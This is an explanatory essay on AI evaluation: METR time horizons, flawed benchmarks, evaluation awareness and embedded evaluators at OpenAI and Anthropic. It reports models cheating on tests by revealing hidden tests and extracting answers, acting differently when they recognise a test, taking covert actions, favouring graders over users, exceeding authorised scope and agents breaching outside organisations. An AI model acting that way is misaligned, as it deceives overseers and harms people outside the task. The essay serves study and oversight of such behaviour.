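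$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

The constant *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. By cheating, METR means that a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and the estimate depends heavily on how it scores those attempts:

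| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The estimates range from a long working day to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change the measured time horizon. Suppose a model properly solves two of the ten longest tasks, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate on them is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. In the first case, the success curve drops below 50% within the range of task lengths tested. In the second, it is still above 50% at the longest tasks, so the horizon is longer than any task tested. Excluding the four cheating attempts gives 33%, but from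 only six results. Excluding cheating also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule is fair for comparing models, but it is not cautious when the safety claim is that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because the test can't show whether a model that cheated to get the answer could also have worked it out.

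METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is more a judgement informed by the developer's data than a measurement of the model's limits.

Even a precise horizon would say little about reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. With *h* = 11.3 hours and *b* = 1, the formula gives 80% success on tasks of about 2.8 hours and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes. (The value of *b* is illustrative.)

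Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too small and biased a sample of people and that its tasks are contrived. For example, a program scores every task, and none involves working with other agents. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests. An undetected ability would make the estimated horizon too low and artificial tasks would make it too high, so evaluators can't correct the estimate by adding a margin in one direction.

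Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has not solved the problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

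### Flawed tests

Benchmark scores can mislead even when a model does not cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 coding problems that uses automated tests to check a model's solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

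The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. The auditors chose problems that models had failed, so the rate for the other 362 is probably lower. A model that always wrote correct code might lose up to 16 points because of flawed tests, while one that had memorised the published fixes might lose none, because a flawed test often still accepts the solution its writers had in mind. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorisation more than skill.

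Rechecking the failures and a sample of the passes works here too, but judging whether a long program is correct takes far longer than judging whether a picture contains a sign.

Badly configured tests can also do harm. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

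### Models that recognise a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly convenient password in a file, and may then act differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. A stop-sign detector, by contrast, responds to a picture the same way whether a tester or a car supplies it.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training can reduce scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. OpenAI worked on the study with Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming. The researchers trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. In tests unlike the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and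 0.4% afterwards.

The fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may overstate the improvement, because some of it could come from models recognising tests more often. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness makes covert actions rarer.

More testing of the same kind does not solve this. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests, and misbehaves in 0.5% of the situations it takes for tests and 5% of the others. The testers will measure a rate of 0.95%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in service is 5%. Adding test cases would make the 0.95% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

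METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because a company that detects such behaviour would probably also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to escape detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with a traditional pre-release test, since evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

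Reading a model's reasoning helps only while that reasoning is honest. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models against their chain of thought, which could teach them to hide their intentions. Apollo Research's later work with OpenAI, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), suggests a related problem: as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

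### What happens after a failed check

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

The case shows that a developer can withhold a finished product at considerable commercial cost. Because those tests were internal, it is not evidence that an outside evaluator could have made OpenAI do so.

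Withholding a release also prevents less harm with a language model than with a detector. A detector can't cause a crash if it is never installed in a car, but a language model can do damage inside the company developing it, where staff may use it for months before any release, including to write code for its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as a main objection to testing only the final version. It cites the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The incident arose much earlier in development than any pre-release test would have.

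### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap by working inside the company during development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to using them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

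According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and share their conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising such work around the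 developer's safety claims, each of which the evaluators try to verify or refute. An AMLAS assurance argument has much the same structure.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings.

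The arrangements so far differ widely in what evaluators can see and publish:

| Evaluation | Access | Time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, through an API | 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| METR, research speed at Anthropic | Internal scores, training data and interviews | 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
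| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and researchers | 4 months | OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | 6 weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet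 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What deeper access revealed

The best evidence for deeper access comes from METR's 11 weeks of research at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI and that external testing was consistent with this, although METR's ten-day test was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

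On 5 November, METR published a different picture. It estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On Anthropic's own capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

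Three unreleased models contributed to this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that from public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from a single jump. An evaluator with access only to released models would have had much weaker evidence.

It is still unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level, just below the threshold. The plausible range extends well above and below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. Verifiers checking a stop-sign detector would call a result like this inconclusive and withhold a pass.

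Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

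### Objections and compulsory audits

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people reading everything an employee can read would have little time to design their own tests.

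Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess, even when they take no fee. A company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the question of who should pay evaluators is unsettled, and describes an early conflict over contact with them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

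Evaluators' right to describe restrictions offers some protection, since it lets readers know where evidence is missing. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said. Transluce will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make different evaluations easier to compare.

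All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can let them lapse. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, provides for mandatory annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A developer with a legal duty to be audited cannot opt out, but it may still influence who does the audit.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic published its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and released Opus 5.5 in September. Auditors will therefore do better to examine a company's procedures than any single model. They can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept its monitors on and recorded its failures without a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.
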